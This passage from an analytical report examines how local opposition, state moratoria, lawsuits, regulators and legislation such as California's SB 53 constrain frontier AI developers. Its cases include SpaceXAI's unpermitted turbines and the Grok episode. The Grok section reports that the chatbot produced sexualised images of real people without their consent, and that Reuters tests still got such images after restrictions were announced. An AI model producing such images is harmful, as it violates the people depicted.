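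A project counted as blocked can return at another site. The $18 billion blocked total included a $14 billion campus in Arizona, which the developer Tract withdrew in May 2024 after residents fought the rezoning. In August, Tract announced a similar project nearby, this time with the local mayor's support. Data Center Watch kept the original in the blocked total because it treats a new proposal at a different site as a separate project. Without the original, the total would have been about $3.8 billion. The delayed total included projects that officials had since approved, such as a 300-megawatt site in Powhatan County, Virginia, which still needed a substation and power lines.

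Attributing each delay to opposition is also difficult. Natelli Investments withdrew a 250-megawatt project in Wake County, North Carolina, after months of protests, but blamed a change in zoning rules that had delayed construction. Residents may have contributed to that change, or the project may have had other problems. Data Center Watch warns that blaming opposition alone oversimplifies, and Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy, makes the same point about permitting and regulation. Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, a firm that advises clients on political risks to data centres, so it has a commercial interest in the risk looking large, which is a reason to check its totals against others. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline had only nine cancelled projects in its database and found that most troubled projects faced delays, according to Axios' *Global AI data center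 boom hits delays* (2026).

Projects run late for many reasons besides local resistance. Denning (2026), in *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance*, cites an estimate that perhaps half the data centres due to open in 2026 would be delayed, and names trouble getting electricity as a big reason alongside resistance.

The projects affected in the two quarters of 2026 had a combined announced value of $198 billion, or 27% of the $745 billion that the largest cloud companies expected to invest that year. This comparison overstates the opposition's strength because an announced value usually covers several years of construction, while the $745 billion is for one year. Most of the affected projects were also only delayed, and developers would never have built some of the others anyway. If 25% of the $198 billion were never built, the loss would be about 7% of one year's investment.

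### Moratoria in New York, Maine and Texas

In a June 2026 Heatmap Pro poll that Rogelberg cites, seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near their homes. The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* reports that the public was about evenly divided nine months earlier, and that Gallup also found 70% opposition. Kevin O'Leary, an investor behind a $100 billion project in Utah, claims that Chinese money supports the national opposition groups, but experts told Rogelberg's magazine there was little evidence for this.

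Several states have turned this opposition into pauses or come close to it. The table gives their status at the end of November 2026.

| Measure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York governor's order | New data centres of 50 megawatts or more, for up to a year | In force since 14 July |
| New York Legislature's bill | Data centres of 20 megawatts or more | Passed in June; the governor has until the end of the year to sign or veto it |
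| Maine's bill | Data centres of 20 megawatts or more, until 2027 | Vetoed |
| Texas permit pause | Environmental permits for data centres | Began 21 September; ended 16 November |
| Texas grid pause | Power-up approvals at 75 megawatts or more, and the first group study of large users | Began 3 August; no public sign that it has ended |

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, rejected a "flat-out moratorium" on data centres in May but ordered one in July. Her order gives the state time to study their electricity use, water use and noise. The Legislature's bill would also make data centres produce their own energy, some of it renewable. WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026) reports that Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, supports Hochul's approach over the bill. The developers evidently expect her pause to hurt them less than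 the bill would. Hochul had not acted on the data centre bill by 23 November, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

New York's voters back the pause but care more about other issues. A Siena University poll found two-to-one support for it in August, and in September 63% said they wouldn't want a data centre in their part of the state even after the pause expired. Yet in an October Quinnipiac University poll, only 2% of likely voters called AI data centres the most important issue in the governor's race.

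Maine's Legislature passed a bill for a statewide pause on data centres in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. She said she would have signed it if it had exempted one project in the town of Jay, which had strong local support. She did sign a law barring data centres from state tax incentives.

The Texas pauses came from Governor Greg Abbott, who had previously welcomed the industry. On 3 August he ordered an audit of data centres seeking to join the grid, and ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, stopped approving large new connections the same day. The requests in its queue totalled 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand. Many were speculative, and some developers had asked for power at several sites. When ERCOT sorted the projects in September, it conditionally placed only 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large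 Loads*.

Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits in September, but the state's environmental agency resumed issuing them on 16 November, before ERCOT had finished its audit. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December, and the commission that oversees it will discuss them a week later. Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office in January and has promised an immediate moratorium, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

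### What opponents get

Hochul says she wants progress without "a higher utility bill, deleted water supply, or noise pollution" (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). Opponents elsewhere mostly ask for the same things, and these are the demands they tend to win. A proposed standard contract in Texas would make large users pay the full cost of the equipment that connects them to the grid. Virginia now makes big cloud companies pay for transmission lines that only their data centres need, according to Tom's Hardware. Some companies have offered to cover such costs.

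Communities can also ask for money. Hochul has suggested that developers pay the host community $1 million for each megawatt, which would come to $1 billion for the site that East Fishkill feared. That would transform a town's budget, but it would not transform the economics of frontier AI. A megawatt runs nearly 800 H100 chips, not counting the power needed for cooling. At the rental price of $5.60 per chip-hour used earlier, those chips would bring in about $105,000 a day, so the fee would equal less than two weeks' rent.

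Gradient Flow argues that communities' bargaining power is growing. Two years ago companies sought tax exemptions and subsidies. Some local officials now think they can refuse these and demand more in return. The gains can be substantial. For example, Microsoft expected to pay the village of Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin (population about 28,000) about $19.6 million in property taxes in 2026.

Even a generous payment won't satisfy everyone. Some residents see it as an attempt to buy their consent. In Gradient Flow's view, many complain about water or noise to express a wider objection to having AI forced on them. If that is right, quieter fans and recycled cooling water will win over fewer opponents than companies hope.

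The benefits companies promise can also be uncertain. In Abilene, Texas, where Stargate has its largest operating campus, Oracle representatives have promised 1,000 long-term jobs, but a newspaper estimated that running the site would take about 100 staff. Rents in the city have risen by nearly 50%, according to Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*.

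### Does it slow frontier training?

Abilene is also a good test of whether state pauses affect frontier developers. By 10 September, Oracle had delivered six of the campus's eight buildings, or 618 megawatts by the research group Epoch AI's calculation. That is over three times the server power needed for the earlier example of a 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run. Epoch estimates that the last two buildings came online around 1 November, when both Texas pauses were in force, though Oracle has not confirmed this. The first data-centre permit after the permit pause apparently went to SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, for a $24 billion project at Starbase, its company town. Activists had protested against that project too.

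Kern finds that the Texas projects actually being built have a customer and their own power. Frontier developers can supply both, so a pause on grid connections may hurt speculative builders far more than it hurts OpenAI or SpaceXAI. Generating power on site creates a separate political problem, because neighbours who would accept a data centre may fight a gas plant. SpaceXAI has faced this problem over its turbines in Southaven, Mississippi.

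If opponents stop a frontier site, the developer can often build elsewhere, as Tract did. Gradient Flow warns that a patchwork of local bans may push data centres towards places with weaker environmental rules or less democratic oversight. Relocating within the country gets harder as more states adopt moratoria, and at least 15 states besides New York were considering a ban or moratorium by late October. Even a successful move takes time, because the developer has to find land, power and willing officials again.

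Local refusals probably delay frontier training only modestly. If compute grows fourfold a year, as assumed earlier, a developer that permanently lost a tenth of its capacity to local opposition would reach any given level of compute about four weeks late. Losing a quarter would delay it by two and a half months. The delay to its best models could be shorter if it limited customers' use before cutting training. Nobody has measured the actual loss. A nationwide moratorium lasting several years would have a much larger effect than these figures suggest.

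Some opponents would welcome even a few weeks' delay. Gradient Flow lists AI safety advocates among those fighting data centres, along with environmentalists, social conservatives and labour activists, all of whom want to slow development. But local opposition is not known to have secured any condition on how a company builds its models. The concessions on record concern land, power, water, noise and money. A town could ask a developer to promise longer safety tests in return for a permit, but zoning and environmental law gives it little authority over software, and the developer could train the model in another state. Local officials also couldn't check from outside whether the developer kept the promise.

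## How do companies that own their data centres respond?

A developer that builds its own data centres has to deal with permits, power supplies and neighbours, while a renter leaves most of that to its landlord. SpaceXAI, which builds its own, has faced two very different kinds of pressure. Since 2024 it has been in a dispute with people in Memphis, Tennessee, and nearby Southaven, Mississippi, over the gas turbines that power its data centres. In January 2026 it also faced an international outcry when its chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised pictures of real people.

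### Turbines first, permits later

SpaceXAI built its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, faster than the local utility could connect it to the grid, so it brought in gas turbines. According to the *Complaint* (2026) by the NAACP, a US civil-rights organisation, 16 turbines were powering the site by August 2024. By the end of March 2025 there were 35, with a combined capacity of 421 megawatts. The company had not applied for an air permit before it started running them. The NAACP became involved because the site is next to Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood.

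In June 2025 the NAACP warned that it would sue. The company replied that the turbines complied with "all applicable laws", as Semafor's *NAACP plans to sue Musk’s AI company over Memphis facility pollution* (2025) reports. It later removed 20 turbines and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's AI*. The permit limited their emissions of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog, to 87 tons a year. The threat of a lawsuit probably sped up the permit, but the company already needed fewer turbines because the utility had begun to supply the site that spring.

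For Colossus 2, a larger data centre in Memphis, SpaceXAI put the turbines about a mile away, across the state line in Southaven. In July 2025 one of its executives told Mississippi's environmental regulator that he believed the company could run them without permits. The regulator agreed four days later, reasoning that the turbines were "mobile", because they would stay on trailers, and that they would be gone within 12 months. Each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is 100 feet long, according to the NAACP's description in Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*.

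The first three turbines arrived on 1 August 2025. There were 18 on the site by the end of October and 27 by early January. The NAACP sued in April 2026, but the company kept adding turbines and had 69 by the end of July.

Mississippi has also given the company a permit for a permanent plant with 41 turbines of different models. Comparing this plant with the first 27 temporary turbines shows what a permit can change.

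| | 27 temporary turbines | 41 permanent turbines |
|---|---|---|
| Air permit | None | Yes |
| Capacity | 495 MW | 1,200 MW |
| Nitrogen oxides a year | About 1,700 tons | At most 423 tons |
| Tons per megawatt | 3.4 | 0.35 |

The permanent plant is allowed to emit only about a tenth as much per megawatt as the temporary turbines could. The comparison is rough, because the first column is the NAACP's estimate of what the temporary turbines could emit and the second is a legal limit. A clear physical reason for much of the difference is that, by the NAACP's account, 13 of the 27 temporary turbines lacked the catalytic equipment that removes nitrogen oxides from exhaust. Under the Clean Air Act, a plant as large as the permanent one must use the best available pollution controls and get its permit before construction starts. By relying on the exemption, SpaceXAI could run Colossus 2 for months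 before the cleaner plant was ready.

### The Justice Department takes the company's side

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue a polluter when officials don't act. In May 2026 the NAACP also asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines while the case continued. In June the Justice Department asked to join the lawsuit and asked the court to dismiss the case.

The Justice Department argued that the NAACP was threatening national security by trying to cut off power to AI that supported military operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Says xAI Gas Turbines Needed for National Security* (2026). Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* reports that the Pentagon told the court it used a version of Grok for targeting and intelligence. *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) reports that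 the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) backed the request in July. His support was awkward because the EPA had written in January that a turbine on a trailer could still count as stationary.

On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown let the government take part in the case but denied its request to dismiss the lawsuit. *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (Katherine Lin, 2026) quotes her as writing that Congress meant individuals to be able to sue even when governments "decline to enforce the Clean Air Act". Brown did not consider the national-security concerns relevant.

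On 30 October she also refused SpaceXAI's own request to dismiss the case. The company had argued that it relied on the state's letter. According to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026), Brown accepted that the state had told the company its position, but held that this position did not bind the court and that the turbines were not mobile sources. The Vanguard USA reports that she also rejected the company's claims that the NAACP had no standing to sue and that citizen suits are unconstitutional.

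Brown has rejected the company's main defence but has not decided whether it must pay or shut anything down. The turbines may still run for some time. The court scheduled a hearing on the requested injunction for 24 August but had not ruled on the request by early November. Mississippi's regulator says the October opinion does not bind it (Mississippi Today, *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges*). At the end of November the federal government was seeking permission to appeal Brown's refusal to dismiss the case (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*).

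### A year's penalties

The maximum penalty under the Clean Air Act is $124,426 per day for each violation. Over a year, one continuous violation would cost

$124,426 × 365 = $45.4 million

which is about 0.2% of the $20 billion that SpaceXAI has said it will invest in Southaven. The NAACP makes three claims: that the company had no state permit, that it had no federal permit for a major source of pollution, and that it broke the rules on hazardous pollutants such as formaldehyde. If the court counted these separately, the maximum would rise to $136 million a year, or 0.7% of the investment. If it treated each of the 69 turbines as a separate violation of a single rule, the maximum would be $3.1 billion a year, or about 16%. The complaint treats the plant as one source, however, so the lower figures are more likely. Courts can also impose less than the maximum, and they consider whether the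 company acted in good faith. The state's letter would probably help SpaceXAI on that point.

The penalty looks even smaller when compared with the value of the electricity. At the rental price used earlier for H100 chips, one megawatt supports computing worth about $105,000 a day. The daily penalty for one violation therefore equals the rent from about 1.2 megawatts, while the first 27 turbines could supply 495 megawatts. Rent is not profit, and Colossus 2 uses newer chips, but the gap is so large that better figures would hardly change the conclusion. A company that cared only about money would pay the penalty and keep its turbines running. An injunction would be far more powerful because the company couldn't pay to avoid it.

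SpaceXAI also started building in Southaven before it had the permits that protect nearby water from construction runoff. State inspectors confirmed this in July 2026, and the regulator threatened the maximum penalty of $25,000 a day. The company told investors it might have to pay up to $6.1 million, according to Mississippi Today. That is trivial for a company of this size. At the end of October, Musk announced two more data centres for the same site (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*).

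### Why the temporary turbines are going

On 30 July 2026 SpaceXAI announced an agreement with the state regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center*). The removal will take until July 2027 (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*). The company said it had switched off 11 by the end of August (Bennett, 2026, *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*).

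The NAACP's lawsuit may have pushed the company to commit to a public timetable, but there is little evidence that it made the company give up power it had planned to keep. The NAACP had sued three and a half months before the announcement, and a congressman had written to Musk two days before it to complain about the turbines. But the state's exemption lasted only 12 months, and the first turbines had arrived on 1 August 2025, so the company was about to run out of time anyway. It already had its permit for the permanent plant when the NAACP sued. The state gave some of the temporary turbines five more months because the permanent ones were late.

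The permanent plant was challenged separately, but the state's permit board upheld its earlier approval after a hearing on 9 and 10 November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). Residents have a separate lawsuit over noise, which the permit may do little to resolve.

### Moving to friendlier ground

The company is also expanding in other states, including Arizona, where it wants to build a $50 billion campus that would eventually use six gigawatts. It applied under the name Tombstone Resources LLC, and its involvement became public only at a town hall on 4 November. A SpaceX representative told residents that using the company's own name "draws attention" from outside the county, according to Teslarati's *SpaceX hid behind another name in the Arizona desert*. The secrecy gave residents less time to organise, but about 2,400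 people have signed a petition against the campus. A county commission will hold a hearing on 9 December.

On the same day, the city commission of Starbase, Texas, will consider a tax reduction for SpaceX's $24 billion power plant and computing centre there. Most of Starbase's voters are SpaceX employees or their relatives, so the company can expect less opposition there than elsewhere. In November, voters across the country rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to CNA's *SpaceX plans $24 billion gas power plant, data center project in Texas*.

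The moratorium that Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised could delay SpaceX's planned Texas data centre even with the town's support. SpaceX's 748-megawatt power plant would let it avoid the long wait for a grid connection but would still need environmental approval, as TechRadar's *SpaceX plans massive $24 billion gas-powered Texas data center* reports.

SpaceX is also trying to reduce its dependence on equipment makers. Buyers of some large gas turbines face waits of more than five years, according to an Oak Ridge report cited by The Vanguard USA. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports that SpaceX has begun to make turbine blades itself. This may get it turbines sooner but won't help it obtain a permit to run them.

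### The Grok pictures

At the end of December 2025, users of Musk's social network X began asking Grok to alter photographs of women, often to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok posted the results publicly, and some appeared to show children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

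The company did not take the complaints seriously at first. Musk posted laughing emojis in response to some of the bikini pictures, and the company answered journalists' requests for comment with an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies". On 3 January Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, which put the responsibility on users and left the tool unchanged.

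On 9 January, X restricted image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers. By then Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had demanded an explanation, and the European Commission had ordered X to keep its documents about Grok. The restriction made users easier to identify, because they had to give payment details, but it also let X charge for the feature. People could still generate images for free in the separate Grok app. The British prime minister's office called the change insulting to victims.

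Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January. On 12 January, Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. California's attorney general announced his own investigation two days later.

Later on 14 January, X said Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also said it would stop users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in places where such pictures are illegal.

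Reuters reporters then tested the Grok chatbot with photographs of themselves and colleagues, and told it that the people in them had not consented. It produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts in one round, and in 29 of 43 in another later in January. Competing chatbots refused similar requests. The tests show that the company had not dealt with the problem throughout its products, but they were small and took place in private chats, so they don't measure how well the restriction worked on Grok's public account.

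Malaysia restored access to Grok in late January and Indonesia did so, with conditions, in early February, after the company explained its new safeguards. The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January. In Britain, Ofcom was investigating X as a social network, but it said in February that it could not investigate how the separate Grok app created images because of how the law treats chatbots. A developer can therefore face different duties for the same model depending on which product people use to reach it.

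### Which pressure came before each concession?

| Concession by SpaceXAI | Pressure shortly before it | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Removes 20 turbines in Memphis and gets permits for 15, 2025 | Local protests; the NAACP's threat to sue | The site had begun to receive grid power |
| Limits Grok's images on X to subscribers, 9 January 2026 | Public outcry; questions from regulators | A chance to sell subscriptions |
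| Restricts edits of real people, 14 January 2026 | Two national blocks; formal investigations | Fear of losing its place in app stores |
| Agrees to remove 69 turbines, July 2026 | The NAACP's lawsuit and request for an injunction; a congressman's letter | The 12-month exemption was running out and a permanent plant was coming |

The image restriction of 14 January is the best evidence that outside pressure changed the company's conduct. The company had mocked the complaints for days, then made a weak concession. It made a stronger one only after two countries had blocked the service and regulators had started formal investigations. It had no obvious technical reason to act on that day. Public anger alone had achieved very little, though it probably prompted the governments to act.

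Changing Grok also took much less time than replacing the turbines. A developer can restrict a feature within hours, and SpaceXAI could do so without shutting down its chatbot. If SpaceXAI had switched off its turbines before the permanent plant was ready, Colossus 2 might have lost much of its power.

Owning its data centres made no difference to SpaceXAI in the image dispute. Indonesia and Malaysia could block Grok without any control over the data centres in Memphis. The company also depended on Apple and Google to distribute its app. On 9 January, three US senators asked both companies to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Neither did, but SpaceXAI could not have replaced those stores if they had.

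### How the large cloud companies answer their neighbours

Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta have mostly been more conciliatory. In January 2026 Microsoft published a plan called Community-First AI Infrastructure. The company promised to pay electricity rates high enough to keep its data centres from raising other customers' bills, to put back more water than it used, and to stop asking for local property tax breaks. A few months earlier it had given up a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another in the area.

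Google withdrew a proposed data centre in Indianapolis in September 2025, just before the city council was due to vote on it. It has also agreed with two utilities to reduce some of its machine-learning work when electricity demand is high, which helps the grid because utilities build enough capacity to meet the year's highest demand. In December 2025, Google agreed to buy Intersect, a company that develops power plants alongside data centres, for $4.75 billion.

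Amazon wanted to draw more power for a data-centre campus in Pennsylvania directly from the nuclear plant next door. Other utilities objected that the campus would use the grid's services without paying its share, and federal regulators rejected the arrangement in November 2024. The rejection led Amazon and the plant's owner to agree on a larger purchase of up to 1,920 megawatts, delivered over the grid, which requires Amazon to pay for transmission.

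Meta has signed agreements for nuclear power and is relying on new gas plants for its enormous data centre in Louisiana. Entergy, the utility building the plants, promised that its other customers would not have to pay for the project's power infrastructure. Harress reports that Entergy officials have since backed away from that promise. Meta's contract with Entergy runs for 15 years, but gas plants usually last 30 years or more, so other customers may have to pay for capacity that Meta no longer wants.

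In March 2026 all four companies, along with OpenAI, Oracle and SpaceXAI, signed a pledge at the White House to supply or buy the power their new data centres need and to pay for the grid improvements. They face no penalty for breaking it. Microsoft can also change its community plan at any time, except where it has put a promise into a contract or a regulator has made the promise part of the official rates.

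Official rates are much stronger than voluntary promises. Since 2025 the utility AEP Ohio has required new data centres above 25 megawatts to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. After the rule came in, data centres' requests for power in AEP Ohio's area fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many had been speculative. A voluntary promise can't have this effect, because speculative developers would not make it.

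None of these promises concerns model safety, and they also fit the companies' commercial interests. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres can afford to pay for a substation, and a delay may cost it more, so paying makes sense even if it cares nothing about its neighbours.

### What custom chips change

Owners can also design their own chips. Google has its TPUs, Amazon has Trainium, Microsoft has Maia and Meta has MTIA. These chips reduce the companies' dependence on Nvidia, which can charge high prices and decide which customers get scarce chips first. A company can also save electricity by designing a chip for the calculations its models use most.

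However, a custom chip usually comes from the same factories as Nvidia's. Google's TPUs depend on TSMC's advanced manufacturing and on high-bandwidth memory from the same few suppliers. Google also relies on firms such as Broadcom to help turn its designs into finished chips. If an earthquake or a blockade stopped production in Taiwan, Google would be short of new chips along with everyone else. American export controls are also based on a chip's performance, regardless of who designed it, so Google would need a licence to send a powerful TPU to China.

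SpaceX wants to go further by building an AI chip complex with Tesla, called Terafab. TechRadar reports that it is considering a gas plant near Houston to power the complex. If the factory succeeds, SpaceX would depend less on TSMC but would still need ASML's lithography machines to make the most advanced chips. It would also need new environmental permits and have to deal with new neighbours.

Custom chips could also make future regulation harder. If a government wanted every AI chip to report its location or stop working when a licence expired, it could require Nvidia to build these features into the chips it sells to developers. But Google designs chips for its own use, so it would have both the knowledge and the motive to leave a weakness in these features. Officials would need independent inspectors or some check at the factory.

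A company with its own chips also gains power over companies that use them. Google depends less on Nvidia because it has its own chips, called TPUs. Anthropic trains Claude partly on TPUs and could not easily get them elsewhere, which makes it somewhat more dependent on Google.

### Owners and renters compared

The table compares typical owners and renters, though real companies are often a mixture.

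| Lever | Infrastructure owner | Renter |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Has to obtain the chips itself; its own designs avoid Nvidia but usually not TSMC | Depends on the same factories through its landlords, but may be able to switch between kinds of chip |
| A landlord's decision to cut off access | No effect on its own sites | Could lose computing power at once, or after a notice period |
| A government order to withdraw a model | Has to comply | Has to comply, and the government can also go to its landlord |
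| Lawsuits and fines over a model | Owns valuable assets that could pay for the harm | Has fewer physical assets, and large rents to pay |
| Permits and environmental law | Applies for permits and defends lawsuits itself | The landlord does this, but the renter may get its capacity late |
| Electricity rates | Pays the utility | Usually pays through its rent |
| Loss of customers | May have other income, but still has to pay for its machines | Still owes rent unless its contracts let it leave |
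| Loss of staff | Hard to replace them | Hard to replace them |

Owning data centres protects a developer from a landlord that might cut it off, or report it to the government as Amazon reportedly did before the June order. But the owner depends instead on many other suppliers, including turbine makers, utilities, lenders and chip factories. Of these, perhaps only the company that supplies its power or gas could switch off a finished data centre as easily as a landlord could.

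The claim that ownership protects a company from its critics is much weaker. SpaceXAI could ignore complaints partly because Musk controls it and because SpaceX has other sources of income, such as rocket launches and satellite internet. It would still have those advantages if it rented every chip. Anthropic rents most of its computing power, yet it refused the Pentagon's demands at a cost it estimates in the billions of dollars. The people who control a company, and the money they have, seem to affect how it handles criticism more than whether it owns its data centres.

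Owners are more exposed than tenants to permit requirements and environmental law. The NAACP sued SpaceXAI because it owned and ran the turbines. But a lawsuit against an owner can also affect its tenants. Anthropic started renting Colossus 1 in May 2026, after SpaceXAI had obtained its permit there. If a court had shut down the turbines while Anthropic was using the site, Anthropic could have lost computing power because of a case to which it was not a party.

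Companies that own their data centres and companies that rent both need new chips to keep growing. The main difference is that an owner can keep using the machines it has already paid for during a shortage, while a renter may have to compete for capacity when its contract ends. However, the owner also bears the loss if better chips make its old ones obsolete.

These cases are too few to show how owners generally behave. SpaceXAI moved quickly, fought its neighbours and had the federal government on its side. Microsoft and Google own far more data centres and have often paid up or gone elsewhere, so ownership alone can't explain SpaceXAI's conduct. The cases are better evidence of which outsiders can act against a developer. For example, an owner can face a citizen suit over its power plant, and a foreign government can block its chatbot.

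A company that switches from renting to owning would be a better test, because its leaders and products would stay much the same. Anthropic is starting to make this switch with its leased chips and 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators. If ownership matters as much as claimed, over the next few years Anthropic should become less vulnerable to its landlords and more likely to have to defend an air permit in court.

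## How does public pressure become binding law, and what stops it?

In September 2025 Gallup found that 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed AI development (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). A year later Congress still hadn't passed a general law on frontier AI. Some House Democrats asked the speaker to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards (CBS News, 2026, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*).

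Public opinion does little by itself, and so do legal powers without political support. The Commerce Department had the power all along to blacklist Megaspeed, the Singaporean company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, but took no action against it for months. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, after weeks of headlines about the company's ties to Nvidia's chief executive had angered members of both parties.

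The levers are hard to rank one at a time because a protest may change nothing until an official acts on it, and officials may not use their powers until someone protests.

### Persuasion with a penalty behind it

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite explained how a regulator can combine mild and severe measures in an enforcement pyramid. Persuasion forms the wide base because it takes few resources and settles most cases. If a company won't cooperate, the regulator moves up to a warning, then a fine, and eventually criminal charges or the loss of a licence. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

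Persuasion works in this scheme because the company knows what will follow if it refuses. Companies can easily ignore a regulator that can impose only small fines, and they know that a regulator with only a drastic penalty will hesitate to close a business over a minor offence.

| Step in the pyramid | Nearest US equivalent for a frontier developer in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | Voluntary review of models before release |
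| Warning | A demand for documents from the FTC |
| Fine | Up to $1 million per violation under California's SB 53 |
| Criminal charge | Possible under export law |
| Suspension | A Commerce Department order restricting access to a model |
| Loss of licence | None, because developers don't need a licence |

By the government's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Claude Fable 5, then went almost straight to an order that took it offline worldwide. The federal government had no modest fine or partial restriction designed for the situation. The order made later persuasion more effective because every developer now knew that the Commerce Department might act. But if another company reports a small flaw next year, officials will again have few options between a request and a shutdown that affects millions of people.

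The pyramid also has a weakness when a single failure could be catastrophic. A regulator that starts with persuasion gives the company time to comply, and a model that can already do serious damage may do it during that time.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California tried to write binding rules for frontier developers in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action promoted the bill. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), they pointed out that 32 of Forbes magazine's top 50 AI companies had their headquarters in the state. The bill would therefore have set a national standard in practice, and it set off an intense lobbying campaign, according to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024).

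Wiener weakened the bill that August, partly at Anthropic's suggestion, by limiting the state's power to sue a developer before any harm had occurred. OpenAI still opposed it and argued that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government. The Legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

Newsom objected that SB 1047 applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting. SiliconANGLE's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom shoots down divisive AI safety bill SB 1047* (2024) notes that he sided with most of Silicon Valley and several leading Democrats. But he wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he asked a group of experts to recommend something better. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their recommendations.

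The table compares the two bills. It draws on California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), which analyzes the July version, and California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), which analyzes the near-final one.

| Duty | SB 1047 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required before training | Required and public | Required and public |
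| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Developer must disclose whether it has it | Not required |
| Outside audits | Required | Yearly from 2030 | Not required |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Duties on companies that supply compute | Yes | No | No |
| State board for frontier models | Yes | No | No |
| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes |

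Newsom's veto ended the attempt to ban dangerous releases, and Wiener did not revive it. The experts had stressed transparency, so SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish what they do. They had also recommended outside assessments, which is why the Assembly committee added yearly audits in July. The committee scheduled the audits to start in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow.

By 5 September the bill no longer required audits. The pressure to drop them probably came from the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups, which had said in July that they would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it. This is an inference from the timing, and the Chamber still opposed the bill in September.

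Other changes that summer also favoured the industry. The July version limited the bill to developers with over $100 million in yearly revenue, to spare startups, and the final version set the threshold for the main duties at $500 million. The attorney general lost the power to update the definition of a large developer, and developers only had to send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use, instead of publishing them. But the bill also became stricter in one way, by lowering the number of deaths that counts as a catastrophe from more than 100 to more than 50.

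The Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It became law on 29 September 2025, exactly one year after the veto.

The bill's sponsors had told legislators that it required very little of large companies beyond what they were already doing voluntarily. That helps explain why it passed and why it forced developers to change so little at first. Still, it meant companies could be fined for breaking promises they could previously drop without legal penalty. California's Justice Department estimated that enforcement would require eight more staff and about $2 million a year, and said it could not do the work without extra funding.

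### What the industry spends

Federal disclosures show that OpenAI spent $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Meta, a much bigger company with many other interests in Washington, spent about $24 million. These sums are small compared with what AI companies and their investors put into the 2026 elections.

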